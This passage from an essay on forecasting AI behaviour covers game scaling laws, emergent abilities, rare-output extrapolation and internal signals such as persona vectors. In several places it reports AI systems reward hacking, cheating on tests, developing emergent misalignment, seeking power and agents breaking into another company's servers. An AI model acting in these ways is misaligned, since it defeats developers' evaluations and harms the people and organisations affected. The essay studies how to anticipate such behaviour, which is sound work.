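Here s is the width of the board and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The line has a floor at the rating of random play and a ceiling at 0. On a 7 × 7 board, it reaches 0 at about 3 × 10^14 operations. A 9 × 9 board needs about 49 times as many, because each extra row multiplies the requirement by seven. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points, enough to win 95% of games against the weaker version. Formulas fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added boards to the fit.

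This is an impressive first-level forecast, but it can only predict a single rating from board width and compute. Two programs with the same rating could play quite differently, or have hidden weaknesses like KataGo's.

The ratings rose smoothly. Before the experiment, Jones didn't know whether they would show "spikes", which might mark the point where a network had learned some key idea. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time, as it would if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, and even if the idea is right, we would learn only the size of the pool.

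Extrapolation can fail at the first level too. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that in checkers and Oware, another board game, ratings rose with network size and then abruptly began to fall. The networks had not reached perfect play, since other training settings produced higher ratings in Oware. The larger networks had become better at late positions, which come up unusually often in these two games, and worse at the more important early ones. Tests of only the smaller networks would not have revealed the decline.

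### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models raise a different problem for extrapolation, because larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call these abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply from that size. A trend line through the smaller models' scores would have predicted continued failure.

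The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers mistakenly suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of network. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training compute, later beat chance without that change.

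Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. (This is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Jonathan Schaeffer who wrote about computer Go.) If an answer has L parts and the model gets each part right with probability p, then under an all-or-nothing score

accuracy ≈ p^L

The table shows five imaginary models, each ten percentage points better than the last at a single step, on problems with ten steps.

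| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises quickly. The jump looks even sharper on a small test. With 100 problems, the first model has a 90% chance of solving none, and the second has a 55% chance. A forecaster who had measured single-step accuracy in the first three models could have extended that trend to 90% and predicted the 35% success rate on whole problems. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is not quite true of real models.

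Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. That figure is less persuasive than the arithmetic experiments, because it would be high anyway if most of the tests used those measures.

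Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation and called it incomplete, since jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has only one part. But a multiple-choice score has a threshold of its own, because a model scores nothing until it gives the right option a higher probability than every other option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general case as

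A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is an underlying score that changes smoothly with scale, τ is the pass mark and A is the reported success rate. If the scores of a model's answers cluster closely together, a small improvement can carry most of them past the pass mark at once.

The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but not ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds sharp rises even in the probability a model gives to the correct token, a measure with no pass mark. It also reports that changing a few of a model's attention heads, the parts that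 relate one token to another, can produce an ability before the model would normally develop it.

Both sides could be right if models learn many small skills abruptly but at different times. The total error would then fall smoothly because it combines many small jumps. A forecaster could predict the total error and still not know which skill was coming next. Breaking a test into steps helps only when someone has written the test, and Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know the full range of tasks these models can perform.

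### Small and unfinished runs

A developer who can't extrapolate a score may still learn something from a cheaper version of the system, and Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a large language model would memorise a particular piece of its training text, such as someone's personal details. They looked at smaller models trained on the same data and at copies of the large model saved early in its training. They argue that such forecasts should catch as many memorised passages as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A missed warning is much worse than a false alarm, because the developer pays for the full training run and ends up with a model that leaks the text.

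Snell and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict when an ability would appear. They fine-tuned models on the task in question, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how the point at which it appeared shifted with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to no fine-tuning. The resulting "emergence law" predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range is useful but limited. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so this method might not have predicted PaLM's success on Word in Context.

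In a third study, Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking during training from warning signs such as falling variety in a model's answers. Their predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking would get a higher risk score than one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method may still raise many false alarms. For example, a method of about this quality might catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 30% of the others. If reward hacking followed 5% of checkpoints, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

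Training the same system several times with different random seeds shows how far to trust a single run. The seed sets the system's starting weights and the order of its data. Barez and colleagues report that language models usually acquire abilities at similar stages whatever the seed, although a few runs differ substantially. Self-play in games with several equilibria may be less consistent, as the two copies of DORA showed.

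These methods can reach the third level for behaviour that someone has already described. Researchers can also use them to discover new behaviour by watching the small system, but a small run may end before a late strategy such as box surfing appears.

### Searching a simulation for strategies

Simulation can also show how people or programs might play a game that nobody has played yet. In 2020, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to explore which strategies would develop under altered chess rules. A chess organiser considering a ban on castling, for example, could train the program under the new rule and study where it put its king. If the same plans appeared in repeated runs, the organiser could reasonably predict that strong players would find them too. This can be a fourth-level forecast about human play, but only because a program has already found those plans.

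Terry (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, objects that such studies may find only one of several good ways to play. Terry's alternative is to search deliberately for as many as possible:

1. Choose a score above which the agents' behaviour counts as competent.
2. Train agents with 150 to 400 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best 16.
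3. Train agents ten more times with each of these 16 combinations, starting from different random weights.
4. Record five videos of each result that passes the required score, then watch them and sort the behaviours by hand.

The search covered 12 systems: eight simulated environments and four variants. They included traffic lights in the German city of Ingolstadt, a crowd crossing a circle, and Pistonball, in which a row of pistons moves up and down to roll a ball across the screen. The agents found several solutions to Pistonball. In some runs, the pistons formed a ramp under the ball. In others, they kept a moving hill behind it or tapped it along from below.

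Terry's abstract reports more than a hundred behaviours, most of them unknown to the people who created the environments. But the table adds up to 86, and 63 of those come from the four versions of Pistonball. The count also depends on how the observer sorts the videos, since "ramp", "wave" and "ramp then wave" are three separate entries. Terry calls the claim that most were unknown anecdotal, and it rests on what the creators remembered expecting. The search also found previously unknown bugs in most of the environments, which gives the claim some support.

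The evidence is stronger that repeating one set-up isn't enough to find every behaviour. In environments with more than two known behaviours, only one combination of settings found them all, and it did so in only one environment. The number of behaviours also depended on the environment's complexity. With the same learning algorithm and type of control, Pistonball produced nine behaviours with five pistons and 18 with 20 pistons.

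A search like this can reach the third level, and even the fourth for a system trained in the same simulation, but it can still miss rare strategies. If a strategy appears in 1% of training runs, ten runs have a 90% chance of missing it. Even 160 runs, the number in Terry's third step, have a 20% chance of missing it, assuming the runs are independent and equally likely to find it. A strategy that needs much longer training won't appear at all.

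Terry hopes to use such searches to test economic policies and disaster plans before anyone tries them. This requires the simulation to contain the features that matter, which is much harder to assume for a stock market than for a row of pistons. The searches would be more reliable for comparing two versions of a simulation, for example to see which strategies disappear when a designer changes a rule.

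### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Some behaviour is so rare that testers would need a very large number of attempts to see it. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. Ten million requests from the public would produce about ten such answers.

Jones and colleagues (2025; not the Jones who studied Hex) estimate this risk from a small test. For each request, they estimate the probability that it will elicit the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, testers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. The highest probabilities in the sample grow predictably with the number of requests. According to Barez and colleagues, testers can use this pattern to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or trying to gain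 power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

The idea belongs to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It concerns the largest values in a sample instead of the average. When large values become rarer at an exponential rate, the largest of n values follows roughly a straight line:

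M(n) = a + b × log₁₀ n

In this case, M(n) is the logarithm of the highest probability among n requests, and a and b come from the test data. The table gives an invented example with b = 0.8.

| Requests | M(n) | Chance of the behaviour on the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | −6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (test) | −5.2 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 (test) | −4.4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000,000 (forecast) | −2.0 | 1 in 100 |

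The effect of a small error in the slope grows with the distance of the forecast. If b is really 0.6, the chance on the worst of ten million requests is about 1 in 400, and if it is 1.0, the chance is 1 in 25. The largest values in the test determine the slope, and there are never many of them. A straight line would also eventually predict a probability above 1, so near that limit the fit needs a scale that stretches out the high probabilities.

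The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. This may be true for ordinary users, but it will not be for people who deliberately look for a weakness, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Within those limits, this is one of the few methods that give a probability for behaviour instead of a general warning. The forecast is at the third level, but someone has to describe the behaviour beforehand. Testers could have used the method to estimate how often an agent would try to break into another company's servers, but they would not have learned from it that agents might set up a message board first.

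### Signals inside the network

If a network develops the mechanism for a behaviour before showing it, measurements inside the network could give early warning. The clearest example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly starts to get them right. Researchers studied this using modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Barez and colleagues explain that the network was gradually building a general method while its test score stayed flat. Measuring the development of that method would have given warning of the sudden improvement. But researchers could design the measurement only after analysing the finished network, when they already knew what to look for.

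One theory explains grokking as a competition between memorised answers and a general method that can fit the same data with smaller weights. Because training usually penalises large weights, the network eventually switches to the general method. The theory predicted that under other conditions a network might generalise only partly, or lose its general method and go back to memorising, and experiments then confirmed both. These are third-level forecasts of new behaviour, but they concern small networks doing arithmetic and may not carry over to large language models.

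For fine-tuning, researchers have used signals that don't require a full account of the network. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, malice or making things up. Software can find the direction from a written description of the trait. If v is that direction and a is the model's activations for one training example, then

projection = (a · v) / |v|

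measures how strongly the example points towards the trait. Barez and colleagues report that changes in personality during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement in this direction. By calculating the projections beforehand, developers can flag whole datasets, or individual examples, that are likely to produce the trait. The survey also describes two 2026 studies that used internal signals to predict whether fine-tuning would cause emergent misalignment or otherwise affect a model's alignment.

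This goes further than Li and colleagues' distance method, which doesn't predict what kind of behaviour to expect. With a persona vector for malice, someone could perhaps have noticed in 2024 that insecure code pointed towards it, but only if they had thought to check code for malice. Checking hundreds of traits automatically partly solves this problem, but it also produces false alarms. If developers tested 500 traits that a dataset did not affect, with a 5% false-alarm rate per check, they would still have about 25 warnings to investigate.

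Nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers find a signal in a finished model, then look for it in checkpoints saved during training. To show that the signal can forecast behaviour, they would need to publish predictions before training ends and count false alarms as well as successes.

### Problems the methods share

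None of these methods defines what counts as unfamiliar, so a forecaster still needs a resolution rule. A laboratory could have predicted how many behaviours a search like Terry's would find, but without such a rule the forecast's score would have depended on how someone sorted the videos.

Most tests also measure only behaviour that someone expected. A safety test might include 200 questions about weapons and 200 about fraud, and a perfect forecast of both scores would not cover anything else the system does. Developers can reserve part of their testing for open-ended observation, but this is slow and hard to score. Terry suggests classifying behaviour automatically to save time. This helps developers process more observations, but a classifier trained on known categories may assign a new strategy to one of them.

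Even an accurate forecast can become outdated once people start using the system. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals where AI reads medical scans. Junior radiologists learn from the program's annotations, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of its errors. Doctors increasingly confirm what the program suggests, and it then learns from their confirmations. A prediction based on a study from the first month, that doctors will catch 90% of the program's mistakes, might be correct at first but badly wrong five years later, even if the program's design hasn't changed.

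A forecast can change the result it predicts. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election prediction that affects turnout by drawing support to the underdog. For AI systems, developers are the people most likely to react. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will cheat on its tests, and the developers fix the problem before release, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and looks like a failure, even if it was correct and useful. A conditional forecast avoids this, for example "if the developers release this version unchanged, it will cheat on at least one test in 100". The developers can then test an unchanged copy in isolation, though they won't learn how the public would have used it.

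Fixes can also cause new behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the information that remained. Developers who change a system in response to a forecast therefore need to forecast its behaviour again.
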